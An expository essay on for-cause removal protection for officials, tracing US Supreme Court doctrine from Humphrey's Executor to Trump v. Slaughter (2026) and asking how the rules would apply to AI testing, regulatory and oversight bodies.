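# For-cause removal protection and accountability in independent AI governance bodies

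## What removal protection is and the two risks it trades between

For-cause removal protection is a legal rule under which an official can be removed only for a sufficient reason, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. Under the alternative, at-will removal, whoever has the power to dismiss an official can do so at any time, for any reason or none. Cabinet ministers usually serve at will. Legislatures have reserved for-cause protection mostly for central bankers, members of regulatory commissions and similar officials whose decisions they wanted to insulate somewhat from the head of government. A public body led by officials with this protection is usually called an independent agency.

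The US Congress began creating agencies of this type in 1887, and the Supreme Court approved the model in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. That approval lasted until *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In that case, six of the nine justices ruled that members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection laws, exercise executive power, meaning the power to carry out the law. The Constitution gives that power to the President, so the majority concluded that the President must be free to dismiss the commissioners at will. On the same day, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep their protection.

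Officials who serve at will may slant or bury a finding to keep their jobs, while those with strong protection may stay for years after losing the confidence of everyone affected by their decisions. In the extreme case, called entrenchment, nobody can remove the official in practice, even if the law allows it.

The same choice arises for AI governance bodies, which are public, private or corporate bodies whose job is to test, regulate or restrain the development of advanced AI. Some are government testers, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department that examines frontier models. These are the most capable AI models of their time, and US bills define them by the computation used in training. Others are regulators, which can write binding rules and punish companies that break them. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) are private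 evaluators licensed by a government to assess whether AI developers control their risks adequately. Company trustees sit on boards or trusts inside AI companies and have a duty to a public mission as well as to investors. A tester or regulator may fear a minister or president, while a private evaluator may fear the licensing authority or the client who pays its fee, and a trustee may fear the shareholders or fellow directors.

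### The American formula

Most US statutes that protect officials list three grounds for dismissal: "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A few, including the Federal Reserve Act, use only the words "for cause". Congress never defined the three terms, and for most of their history neither did the courts. *The Three Permissions* (Manners and Menand, 2021) uses older law to recover what legislators meant by them. Neglect of duty meant failing to perform the duties of the office in a way that injured others. Malfeasance meant committing a wrongful act that injured others while carrying out those duties. Inefficiency came later, as a nineteenth-century complaint about inept officials who got their posts through political connections and wasted public money. Indiana put the three together in 1843, after its railway and canal projects defaulted, and Congress copied the combination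 in 1887 for the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator.

Under these definitions, a president can't dismiss a commissioner over a policy disagreement. For example, a commissioner who brings a case the President would rather drop hasn't neglected the job or done it wrongfully. Some defenders of presidential power read the terms more broadly and count ignoring a presidential directive as inefficiency or neglect. That reading leaves very little protection, since a president can always issue a directive and then dismiss a commissioner who ignores it.

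Manners and Menand also argued that the protection came from the fixed term, not from the three grounds. In English and early American law, they said, an official appointed for a fixed number of years could not be removed before the term ended, short of impeachment. The listed grounds were exceptions that let the President act against a bad official without waiting for Congress. If they are right, a drafter who deletes the grounds and leaves the fixed term makes the official harder to dismiss. The majority in *Slaughter* took the opposite view of executive officers, that a term sets the longest time they may serve and the President may cut it short. The historical argument therefore no longer carries legal weight for US regulators. It still matters to anyone writing the charter of a private evaluator or a company trust, because setting a fixed term without mentioning removal invites a dispute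 over which default applies.

### Four questions for any removal rule

A removal rule has to specify not only the grounds for removal, which get most of the attention, but also who may remove the official, what procedure they must follow, and who reviews the decision.

In US law, who can remove an official depends partly on the official's rank. A principal officer answers directly to the President. An inferior officer is supervised by another officer below the President, often a department head who also has the power to dismiss. Congress has at times claimed a share of the removal power. Between 1867 and 1887, the Tenure of Office Act required the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss many officials. In the First Bank of the United States, founded in 1791, the directors answered only to private stockholders. Who holds the removal power can matter more than how the grounds for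 removal are worded. Someone the official is investigating has a motive to remove them too soon, while someone who depends on the official's goodwill may never act.

The permitted grounds for removal can be any reason, an undefined "cause", or a closed list like the three terms above. When the grounds are vague, the protection depends on who has the final say over what they mean.

Procedure covers notice of the charge and a chance to answer it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court kept a Federal Reserve governor in office because the President had given her neither, and left open whether he had sufficient cause.

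The other three answers bind the remover only if a court can examine the stated reason. Otherwise, the remover judges his or her own compliance, and even a strict list of grounds is unenforceable. The remedy matters too. The government argued in the same case that a wrongly dismissed governor would have to wait until the end of the lawsuit for relief, which would probably be back pay. Three years' back pay would do little for an official whose successor had made all the decisions in the meantime, and even less for the public.

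### The case for protection

Lawyers who defend removal protection usually argue first that it supports expert decision-making. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), forty consumer, privacy and open-markets groups told the Supreme Court that protected commissioners can make unpopular decisions on technical grounds, stay long enough to learn the work, dissent publicly without fear of reprisal, and stand up to powerful industries. As evidence, they contrasted the National Transportation Safety Board, whose members had for-cause protection, with the Federal Aviation Administration, which sits inside a cabinet department and which they accused of deferring to Boeing before the two 737 MAX crashes. The comparison is at most suggestive, because the groups chose the examples and the two agencies do different work. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes, while the FAA certifies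 aircraft and deals with manufacturers every day.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks expertise is the wrong argument for making officials independent. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* (2018), he pointed out that experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. But politicians cannot easily make a promise that people believe will outlast the next election. If a government promises low inflation, firms and workers know it will be tempted to loosen monetary policy for a brief boom shortly before an election, so they raise prices and wages in advance. The promise then fails even if the government meant it. An official who faces no election, and whose professional reputation depends on keeping inflation low, can make the same promise credibly.

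Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, applied this reasoning to AI. He argued that AI companies commit very large sums over many years and can plan around rules they dislike, but not around rules that change every four years or with a president's mood. He also thought that an agency whose specialists could be fired for an unwelcome finding would struggle to hire any, given what the companies pay.

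A legislature that cannot stick to a policy may not stick to the law that insulates the policy either, so removal protection helps only to the extent that repealing a statute is slower and more conspicuous than pressuring an official. Tucker himself would also grant insulation sparingly. His criteria, which the blog Money and Banking reprinted in *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, include a goal that legislators can specify and monitor, reasonably stable public preferences about a major social cost, tools that experts expect to work, and no big choices about who gains and who loses. Mukunda argued that regulating AI is more important than the Federal Reserve's work, since by the industry's own account AI could upend the economy. That bears on the condition about social cost, but Tucker requires all seven of his conditions to be met. An AI tester with a narrow question, such as whether a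 model passes a stated threshold of danger, comes much closer to meeting them than a regulator told to balance safety, innovation and employment. Tucker's reasoning suggests leaving the regulator's decisions to elected politicians.

### The case against it

Chief Justice John Roberts made the opposing argument for the majority in *Slaughter*. When a government uses power badly, he argued, voters should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". In 1789, James Madison described a chain in which the lowest officials depend on those above them, the highest on the President, and the President on the community. Removal protection breaks this chain, because voters angry at a regulator's decision cannot vote against the regulator, and the President can truthfully reply that the law prevented a dismissal. Although Tucker supports independent central banks, he too complained that citizens can vote out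 a government that fails them, but not the unelected officials who failed alongside it.

Roberts added that officials protected from removal by the President still face political pressure. On this view, a removal clause mostly determines which politicians have influence. Members of Congress still control the agency's money and powers, so an official who no longer needs to please the President may pay closer attention to the committee chair.

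Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, accepted that responsiveness to voters has value but argued that the Constitution also values continuity from one government to the next and impartial treatment of people under investigation. Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but shared some of her unease. He noted that Congress has given these agencies power to write rules and judge cases, and that one person now controls all of it. He called electoral accountability "a good thing" that "cannot be the only thing", and wanted the courts to return the rule-writing power to Congress and the judging power to judges and juries.

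The strength of the argument from blame depends on what voters can see. Voters judge the whole of government with a single vote every four years, and a president in a second term will not face them again. A president's party can still lose an election over a disaster that everyone has heard of, but almost certainly not over a tester's quiet decision to drop an awkward finding about an AI model.

### How long a new president waits for a majority

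Most protected boards combine the removal rule with staggered terms, which end in different years so that no single leader can quickly replace the whole board. If a board has five members on five-year terms and one seat falls vacant each year, a new president with no allies on the board must wait until the third year to appoint a majority. The Federal Reserve Board has seven members on staggered 14-year terms (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026), so one seat falls vacant every two years. A president fills two of those seats in a single term and needs about eight years to appoint a majority of four, or a little over six if the first vacancy comes right after the inauguration.

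In general, if a majority is *m* seats and a vacancy comes every *d* years, the wait is between (*m* − 1) × *d* and *m* × *d* years. A legislature can lengthen it by adding seats or spacing the vacancies further apart.

Real boards turn over faster than this because members can leave before their terms end. Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not So Independent Agencies*, noted that early departures may give a president a majority ahead of schedule. Feinstein and Zaring (2024), with data on 684 current and former members of eleven commissions, found that members other than the chair have become more likely to leave early. Partisan-balance requirements shorten the wait further. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence*, 23 of the 33 full-time federal boards have some form of this requirement, typically one that limits any party to a bare majority of seats. A president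 who inherits a five-member board split three to two against his or her party therefore needs only one opponent's seat, which on the yearly schedule comes up between the first year and the third.

If the President can remove members at will, this calculation no longer matters, because the President can dismiss the three opponents on the first day. The two remaining allies then control every vote without any new appointments, provided that two members are enough for the board to act. The partisan-balance rule doesn't prevent this, because it only limits how many members can come from the President's party, without reserving seats for the other party.

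### Controls that do not involve dismissal

Removal is only one way to control an official, so an official who is secure in office can still be under heavy pressure. Datla and Revesz, in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, surveyed US agencies for several features that bear on independence, including removal protection, partisan balance and authority over the budget. These features don't always occur together. The statute of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, contains no removal protection, yet for decades courts and presidents behaved as if it did. Congress also reviewed the commission's budget every year, a form of pressure the Federal Reserve does not face.

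Presidents also choose the chair of many boards, who controls much of the agenda. Legislators can demand reports and call officials to hearings. Courts can strike down a decision without removing the official who made it, which corrects the error and preserves the official's independence. The prospect of reappointment is a subtler influence, because an official who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the appointer as the first one ends, however strict the grounds for dismissal. Limiting officials to a single long term removes that incentive.

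Congress can still use several of these controls after *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the Senate's power to refuse a nominee, general rules of procedure, quorum requirements and supermajority votes. On a board with a bare partisan majority, a supermajority rule would force the President's appointees to win over at least one member of the other party. The rule works only if members of that party remain on the board, so Congress would also have to set a quorum large enough to stop the board from acting after mass dismissals. These requirements would slow the board and at times prevent it from acting at all, which would be awkward for an AI regulator with a few weeks to decide whether a company may release a model.

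Congress can also abolish an agency, break it up or take back its powers. A president who likes the agency as it is can veto such a bill, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto. Gorsuch expected presidents to veto bills that would change the agencies they have just gained control of.

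## The Federal Trade Commission and Humphrey's Executor, 1933 to 2024

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to stop what the statute called "unfair methods of competition". The commission replaced the Bureau of Corporations, a Commerce Department office that investigated large companies and reported to the President. The law's sponsors thought presidential control had made the bureau ineffective. They therefore gave the commission five members with staggered seven-year terms, allowed no party more than three seats, and took the three grounds for dismissal from the railway statute of 1887.

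William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman, joined the commission in 1925. He was an odd fit for a body of neutral experts. Justice Gorsuch noted in his Supreme Court concurrence in *Slaughter* that Humphrey seemed to owe the job mainly to party loyalty and had close ties to timber companies that the commission had investigated. As a commissioner, Humphrey accused his own agency in the press of spreading "Socialistic propaganda". President Herbert Hoover reappointed him in 1931 for a term ending in September 1938.

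Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933 and wanted to remove William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission. The Supreme Court's *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) quotes his letters to Humphrey. In July Roosevelt asked for Humphrey's resignation, saying that he wanted "personnel of my own selection" and meant no criticism of Humphrey or his work. In August he added that their minds did not "go along together" on the commission's policies. Humphrey refused, and on October 7 Roosevelt dismissed him in one sentence that gave no cause. Humphrey insisted that he was still a commissioner until he died the following February. His executor then sued for the unpaid salary, which at $10,000 a year came to about $3,500.

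### How the Court set Myers aside

Roosevelt had good reason to think the dismissal was legal. The Supreme Court's *Myers v. United States* (1926) concerned a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, whom President Woodrow Wilson had dismissed without the Senate consent that a statute required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, ruled that Congress could not impose this condition. He reasoned that the President has a duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed and cannot do so through subordinates he no longer trusts. Taft added that the President could remove even officials who decide cases after a hearing, though the President may not properly influence their decision in a particular case.

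The government first argued in Humphrey's case that the FTC statute did not restrict removal. In *Shurtleff v. United States* (1903), the Court had allowed a president to dismiss a customs appraiser without giving a cause, although the statute listed the same three grounds for removal as the FTC's. But the appraiser had no fixed term, so a strict reading would have let him keep the job for life. Justice George Sutherland, writing for the Court in 1935, found that the FTC commissioners' seven-year terms avoided this problem, and held that a fixed term combined with listed grounds ruled out dismissal on any other ground.

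The government also argued that Congress could make a commission independent without restricting removal. It listed six commissions, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Communications Commission, whose statutes required partisan balance and overlapping terms but contained no removal clause. Sutherland concluded from the records of the 1914 debates that Congress had wanted commissioners to have long and certain tenure.

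Sutherland then had to explain why the Constitution still allowed this limit on removal after *Myers*. He first confined *Myers* to its facts. The case concerned a postmaster, a "purely executive" officer with no legislative or judicial duties, so Sutherland reasoned that Taft's statements about other officials were unnecessary to the result and did not bind later courts.

Sutherland next classified the commission's work. Congress had banned unfair competition without defining it, so the commission had to fill in the details, which he called "quasi-legislative" because it resembled making law. The commission also brought complaints against companies, held hearings and issued orders to stop, which he called "quasi-judicial" because it resembled deciding cases. It also investigated industries and reported to Congress, and a court could ask it to recommend remedies in an antitrust suit. Sutherland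 concluded that the commission acted for Congress and the courts and exercised no part of the President's executive power. He reasoned that if Congress may create such a body and require it to act independently, it may also protect the members from removal without cause, since an official who serves "only during the pleasure of another" will not stay independent of that person.

No justice dissented. The opinion left open a "field of doubt" between postmasters and commissioners, which later cases would have to settle.

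Stanley Reed, who argued the case for the government as Solicitor General, had already pointed out that Cabinet departments also decided disputes over immigration, customs duties, pensions and public land, and that under *Myers* the President could dismiss their heads at will. If such work was executive in a department, it is hard to see why it would not be executive in a commission. Reed also warned that a test based on functions would require courts to treat the same agency differently at different times. Sutherland did not answer either point directly, and both were raised again later.

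### Why Congress kept using the design

Within weeks of *Humphrey's Executor*, according to the Supreme Court dissent in *Slaughter*, the House of Representatives added removal protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board, expressly to write the ruling into the statute. By 1937 Congress had set up about a dozen independent agencies, and a committee appointed by Roosevelt complained of a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government.

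Gorsuch offered a political explanation for this growth. Before 1935, when Congress let an agency write rules or decide cases, it also strengthened the President, who could replace the agency's head with someone more obedient. Removal protection made it safer for Congress to hand over power. Elena Kagan pointed out in 2001, before she joined the Court, that insulating an agency from the President also tends to increase Congress's authority over the agency's work. Former Members of Multimember Boards and Commissions (2025) told the Court that Congress and successive presidents had repeatedly reconsidered and reapproved these boards, and that Congress had relied on the removal limits when it granted the boards powers.

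The former members were defending their own institutions, but Gorsuch and the three dissenters largely accepted the claim about reliance. The claim is still easy to overstate, because Congress was sometimes willing to delegate without removal protection. Gorsuch acknowledged that it also gave broad powers to agencies whose heads had always served at will.

### How the rule grew and then shrank

The Supreme Court first extended *Humphrey's Executor* in *Wiener v. United States* (1958), which concerned a statute that did not mention removal. Congress had set up the War Claims Commission to compensate prisoners of war, internees and religious organizations for injuries and losses in the Second World War. No court or other official could review its decisions. President Dwight Eisenhower dismissed one of its three members in December 1953, saying, as Roosevelt had, that he wanted "personnel of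 my own selection". Justice Felix Frankfurter held for a unanimous Court that the dismissal was unlawful. He reasoned that Congress had told the commission to decide each claim on the evidence and the law, and could not have wanted its members to do so under threat of dismissal. After *Wiener*, an official whose only job was to judge claims could have removal protection even if Congress had not written it into the statute.

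Meanwhile, the distinction behind the rule was weakening. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1952 that "quasi" was "a smooth cover which we draw over our confusion". In three cases between 1976 and 1986, the Court classified more kinds of government work as executive: suing people who break the law, writing binding rules under powers granted by Congress, and interpreting a statute to carry it out. But it treated investigating and informing as work that could simply assist Congress. On this view, an AI tester that examines models and reports its findings has a better claim to be outside the executive than a regulator that writes rules and sues companies.

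The FTC also gained powers. In 1935 the commission had to ask a court of appeals to enforce an order that a company ignored. By the 2020s it could write binding rules on unfair or deceptive practices, threaten companies with financial penalties before a case reached court, and sue for penalties and refunds. It administered about 80 statutes. In 2019 it obtained a $425 million judgment against Equifax, the credit reporting company.

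The Supreme Court justices disagreed in *Slaughter* about how much this growth mattered. Sotomayor argued that the commission's character had hardly changed, because it could investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions from the start. Her history may be right, but it does not support Sutherland's reasoning. If making rules and enforcing them are executive tasks, the commission was already exercising executive power in 1935. The Court conceded this in a 1988 footnote in *Morrison v. Olson*.

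*Morrison* concerned the independent counsel, a prosecutor appointed to investigate crimes by senior officials, whom the Attorney General could dismiss only for good cause. Prosecution is executive work by almost any definition, so the categories from *Humphrey's Executor* could not justify the protection. The Court upheld it anyway, by seven votes to one. Chief Justice William Rehnquist asked instead whether the restriction prevented the President from carrying out his constitutional duties. He thought it did not, because the counsel was an inferior officer with a limited job and the Attorney General could still dismiss the counsel for misconduct.

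Justice Antonin Scalia, the lone dissenter, complained that the majority had thrown *Humphrey's Executor* into a "dustbin". Sotomayor later cited *Morrison* as an expansion of the 1935 rule, while Roberts cited it as evidence that the rule was already collapsing. Both readings have some merit, because *Morrison* widened the range of officials Congress could protect by giving up the original reason for protecting the FTC. From then on, the commission's protection depended on how much interference with the President a majority of justices would tolerate.

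The Supreme Court was less tolerant of removal protection in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). The board supervises the auditors of public companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could dismiss its members only for good cause. The Court assumed that the SEC's commissioners had for-cause protection too. The President therefore could not dismiss a board member, or dismiss the commissioners for refusing to do so. The Court found these two layers of protection unconstitutional because nobody answerable to the President could fully control the board. It struck down the board members' protection, so that the SEC could dismiss them at will, and left the rest of the statute in force.

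Ten years later, in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court considered an agency with a single head. The director of the bureau, which regulates consumer lending, served a five-year term and could be dismissed only on the same three grounds as an FTC commissioner. The Court struck down this protection. It objected that the structure had almost no historical precedent and gave one person, with no colleagues to persuade, a great deal of power beyond the President's control. The five-year term made this worse, since a director appointed in the last year of one presidency could serve through the whole of the next. Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the bureau into a multimember commission. But the Court also remarked that the 1935 conclusion about the FTC had not "withstood the test of time", which made it less certain that a commission's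 protection would survive.

*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the same rule to the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The statute allowed removal "for cause", a looser standard than the three grounds, and the agency regulated far fewer businesses than the consumer bureau. The Court held that neither difference made the protection constitutional, since the President must be able to remove the sole head of an executive agency whatever its size. President Joe Biden dismissed the director the same day. An essay for the Federalist Society, an organization of conservative and libertarian lawyers, observed that Biden was now asserting a power previously associated with Republicans, and suggested that this might encourage the Court to finish its work on the removal power.

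By 2024, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the Supreme Court recognized only two exceptions to at-will removal. One covered inferior officers with limited duties and no authority over policy or administration. The other covered multimember expert agencies that do not wield substantial executive power. The FTC plainly did wield such power, so its removal protection survived mainly because the Court had not yet overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which it did in 2026.

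### What the protection was worth in practice

The two winning lawsuits recovered a few months' salary but put no one back in office. Humphrey died before his case reached the Court, and the War Claims Commission had closed by the time its former member sued. Eisenhower had named that member's replacement the day after the dismissal. Roosevelt and Eisenhower therefore both got the removals they wanted.

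If the clause protected commissioners, it did so by discouraging presidents from trying to remove them. Sotomayor argued that disputes had been "remarkably few and far between", and *Wiener* was the only later case from before 2025 that she counted as involving a multimember commission. She also noted that more than a dozen presidents had accepted the design without vetoing any bill that contained it. But a president who can get what he wants without dismissing commissioners has little reason to dismiss them, so the shortage of disputes does not by itself show that the clause protected them.

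Some presidents had little need to dismiss FTC commissioners because enough terms expired for them to appoint a majority. The first commissioners' terms ended after three, four, five, six and seven years, and every later term lasted seven. One seat therefore comes up each September for five years in a row, and then none does for two years. One term was due to end each September from 1933 to 1935, so Roosevelt could have filled a majority of the commission by the autumn of 1935, about four months after the Court ruled against him, without removing Humphrey.

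If every member serves a full term and the Senate fills each seat promptly, a president who takes office in January with no allies on the commission must wait at least two years and eight months to appoint a third member. The wait can be as long as four years and eight months, which is longer than a presidential term.

In practice the wait was usually much shorter. A new president can immediately choose a chair from among the sitting members, and the outgoing chair customarily resigns. If the commission was split three to two against the president, that resignation made it two to two, and the first appointment gave the president a majority. The wait then depended mostly on Senate confirmation. In the meantime, presidents could also influence what agencies did through the White House budget office. Sotomayor pointed out that the commission's priorities had shifted between the Bush, Obama,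 Trump and Biden administrations, which she took as evidence that protected agencies still responded to elections.

The clause had two narrower effects. It kept up to two members of the other party on the commission, where they could read the files, vote and publish dissents. It also prevented a president from dismissing his own appointees mid-term for bringing a case against a friend or dropping one against an enemy. For an agency that investigates powerful companies, both effects matter more than the date on which control changes hands.

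Even this may have depended more on custom than on statutory wording. As Gorsuch observed, the Federal Election Commission, like the SEC, generally operated independently without a removal clause. *Wiener* may partly explain this, since it showed that courts could infer protection where Congress had written none. But presidents also seem to have left commissioners alone because their predecessors had, a custom that a later president could choose to break.

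## The 2025 firings and Trump v. Slaughter

Donald Trump broke that custom soon after his second term began in January 2025. By July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, he had dismissed dozens of officials from independent commissions whose statutes protected them, and members of at least eight agencies had sued.

When Trump took office in 2025, the FTC had three Democratic commissioners and two Republicans. On his first day he made Andrew Ferguson, one of the Republicans, chair. Lina Khan, the outgoing chair, resigned a few weeks later, which left two members from each party. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse either of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that he was removing them under Article II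 of the Constitution, which sets out the President's powers. Trump had nominated Slaughter in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously.

The dismissals removed the commission's minority. Trump did not need them to win control, because his nominee for Khan's seat was already before the Senate. Both dismissed commissioners sued, but Bedoya formally resigned while the case was under way, so only Slaughter's claim reached the Supreme Court.

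### The Wilcox order

Trump also fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and workers, and her case reached the Supreme Court before Slaughter's. A district judge reinstated her, and the full appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the judge's order because the Supreme Court had never overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended the order, which kept Wilcox out of office while her case continued. The majority thought the government would probably show that the board exercises "considerable executive power", but it did not overturn *Humphrey's Executor*. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* reported that the majority specifically said the Federal Reserve was different.

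*Humphrey's Executor* still bound the lower courts, though the Supreme Court had strongly hinted in *Wilcox* that it would not last. In July a district judge ruled for Slaughter. In September the appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, reasoning that *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the FTC itself, whatever *Wilcox* implied about the labor board. The Supreme Court again sided with the government and took the case before the appeals court had finished with it. According to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*, Justice Elena Kagan objected that the President could now "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence".

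These interim orders had most of the practical effect of a final ruling. Slaughter spent nearly all of the fifteen months between her dismissal and the decision in her case out of office, despite winning in both lower courts. An AI overseer in her position could be out of office while several generations of models were released before learning whether the dismissal was lawful.

### The majority's argument and the dissent's answers

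The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice Roberts began his opinion with the Constitutional Convention's choice of a single President. Most states in the 1780s had weak governors who could act only with a council's consent, and some delegates wanted a national council too, but the Convention refused. Alexander Hamilton defended a single executive by arguing that when several people share executive power, they can hide their faults and the public cannot tell whom to punish.

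Sotomayor replied that having one President does not settle the question of removal. Hamilton, while defending a single executive, wrote that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officials. Roberts answered that scholars still dispute whether "displace" meant remove or replace, and that by 1793 Hamilton counted removal among the President's powers. A country can have one President and still limit the grounds on which he dismisses officials, so the argument from a single executive needs a further step even if Roberts is right about Hamilton.

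Roberts relied on Madison's chain of dependence, which he thought any limit on dismissal would break. In *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, law professor Zachary Price accepted that agency heads must answer to the President but thought dismissal was only one way to achieve this. A president who can reverse an official's decision, or issue a binding order and punish disobedience, may have more control than one who can only fire the official and look for a replacement. Roberts did not explain why these alternatives would be inadequate, perhaps because the case concerned only removal.

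The majority relied heavily on a 1789 debate in the House of Representatives about who could remove the head of the new Department of Foreign Affairs. Some members thought the Senate had to consent to any removal. Others thought Congress could decide who held the removal power, and Madison's group thought the Constitution had already given it to the President. The draft bill said that the secretary would "be removable by the President". Madison's allies persuaded the House to delete those words, which might have suggested that Congress was granting the power, and to insert a clause about who would keep the department's papers whenever the President removed the secretary. Roberts concluded that the House had recognized removal as part of the executive power, and that Congress could not restrict it, just as it could not restrict pardons.

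A clause about papers is weak support for that conclusion. The House was deciding whether the Senate had to take part in removals. Sotomayor pointed out that no version of the bill would have settled whether Congress may limit the grounds for dismissal. She quoted Saikrishna Prakash, a scholar whose work the majority also cited, who concluded in 2006 that the House had not denied Congress that power. Roberts had the stronger argument about Madison, who told the House that Congress had "no right to diminish or modify" the executive power. Sotomayor cited Madison's later remark that an official with judge-like duties perhaps should not serve at the President's pleasure. But Roberts noted that Madison's actual proposal let the President remove that official before his term ended.

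On precedent, Roberts could point out that neither Slaughter nor the dissenters still defended the 1935 claim that the FTC exercised no executive power. Sotomayor answered that the rule had outlived its original justification and that Congress had built dozens of agencies on it. The two also disagreed about whether judges could apply the rule. Roberts listed several competing readings, including one limited to boards balanced by party and another limited to agencies materially identical to the FTC of 1935. Sotomayor traced the recent confusion to the Court's own emergency orders. She has a point about the timing, but a rule whose original justification nobody will defend was always likely to produce disputes about its scope.

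The dissent had more trouble saying where protection would stop. Slaughter's lawyers proposed that courts ask whether Congress had acted reasonably. Roberts replied that Congress could then take over the Environmental Protection Agency, the Commerce Department and most of the Justice Department. Sotomayor observed that Congress had not done so in ninety years, and that courts could still strike down a law that stopped the President from carrying out his constitutional duties. Her answer is reassuring about how Congress behaves but gives judges little to apply. The majority has a similar difficulty, because it exempted the Federal Reserve by comparing it to the early national banks and did not say how close such a comparison must be.

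Gorsuch gave the example of a business that had offended the White House when one person controlled all these agencies. It might fend off the communications regulator, he wrote, and then face a new FTC rule against one of its longstanding practices, a workplace-safety case, and a prosecution for a crime that the SEC had just announced. Part of his remedy was the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to anyone else. No other justice joined his opinion. If a majority came to agree with him, the Court could strike down a statute that simply told an AI commission to keep AI "safe", even if the President could dismiss every member.

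### The executive-power test applied to an AI commission

Roberts declined to define executive power fully, but one sentence serves as a working test: "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power". If Congress created a five-member AI commission and allowed the President to dismiss its members only for neglect or misconduct, whether that protection survived would depend on the commission's powers.

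| Power | Could members with this power keep for-cause protection? |
|---|---|
| Publishing test results | Arguable, especially if companies submit models voluntarily and no legal penalty follows |
| Writing binding rules | No |
| Licensing developers or models | Almost certainly not |
| Adjudicating cases | Not if the commission also makes and enforces the rules; arguable for a body that only judges |
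| Suing companies | No |
| Suspending a model | No, though a power merely to recommend suspension is arguable |

Rulemaking and lawsuits are easy to classify, because the majority treated both as executive when the FTC used them. An AI commission that decided which risks count as unacceptable would be filling in the details of a statute, as the FTC does when it defines unfair practices. An agency that sues must choose whom to pursue and what remedy to demand, and Roberts placed that discretion at the core of executive authority.

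A commission that refuses a license uses a statute to stop a company from doing something it wants to do, which fits the test closely, although licensing was not among the FTC powers that Roberts discussed in detail. Samuel Estreicher, a law professor who had worked on a brief supporting Slaughter, reached a similar view of merger approval, the nearest FTC equivalent. He wrote in The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* that this power now belongs to the President or someone acting for him.

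Roberts counted even the FTC's power to threaten penalties before a case reaches court as executive, and an order suspending a model is more direct. Congress could instead let a commission with removal protection report that a model had crossed a danger threshold, and leave the suspension to a court or to an official whom the President can dismiss. If the statute made suspension automatic after such a report, the commission's claim to protection would weaken, because its report would then determine whether the model was suspended.

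Adjudication is harder to classify. The majority treated the FTC's in-house rulings as executive, but it did not overrule *Wiener*, which had protected the members of a commission that only judged claims. Estreicher suggested two designs that might still qualify for removal protection. In one, the adjudicators' rulings would have no legal effect unless the company accepted them or a court considered the matter afresh. He drew on *FCC v. AT&T*, decided in the same term, where the Court let the FCC assess penalties without a jury because its assessments worked this way. He acknowledged that the case concerned juries, not removal. His other design was a body that judges cases but writes no rules, imposes no penalties and cannot enforce its own orders. Estreicher conceded that advisory adjudicators might give the parties less assurance of independence, and that good candidates might not want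 the job.

Publishing test results has the best chance of keeping removal protection, because Roberts kept the Court's earlier allowance for work limited to investigating and informing. He wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions, but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". A protected tester would therefore probably be safer reporting to Congress than working within the Commerce Department. But Roberts also described investigative powers as "quintessentially executive". The two passages are easier to reconcile if the first covers studies and voluntary tests, and the second covers investigations in which the government can force a company to hand over its model. The Court has not drawn that distinction, and a tester that relies on companies to volunteer their models may never see the ones that most need testing.

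Putting all six powers in one commission would endanger the testers' removal protection along with everyone else's. In earlier cases, the Court usually struck down the removal clause and left the agency's powers in place. Sotomayor suggested that the Court instead strike down any objectionable newer powers of the FTC and keep the protection, but the majority did not take up the idea. So if Congress gave a protected testing body the power to sue, the body could keep both powers while the President gained the ability to dismiss its members at will.

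### Judges, inferior officers and civil servants

Roberts left several questions for later cases. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join that part of the opinion, so it had five votes. It mentioned the Federal Reserve and non-Article III courts, such as the Tax Court, whose judges lack the life tenure that Article III of the Constitution gives ordinary federal judges. Tax Court judges serve 15-year terms and have the same three-part protection that FTC commissioners had. Roberts said only that these courts raise a "different set of questions". Sotomayor asked why they should, given that the majority regards judging by executive agencies as executive power.

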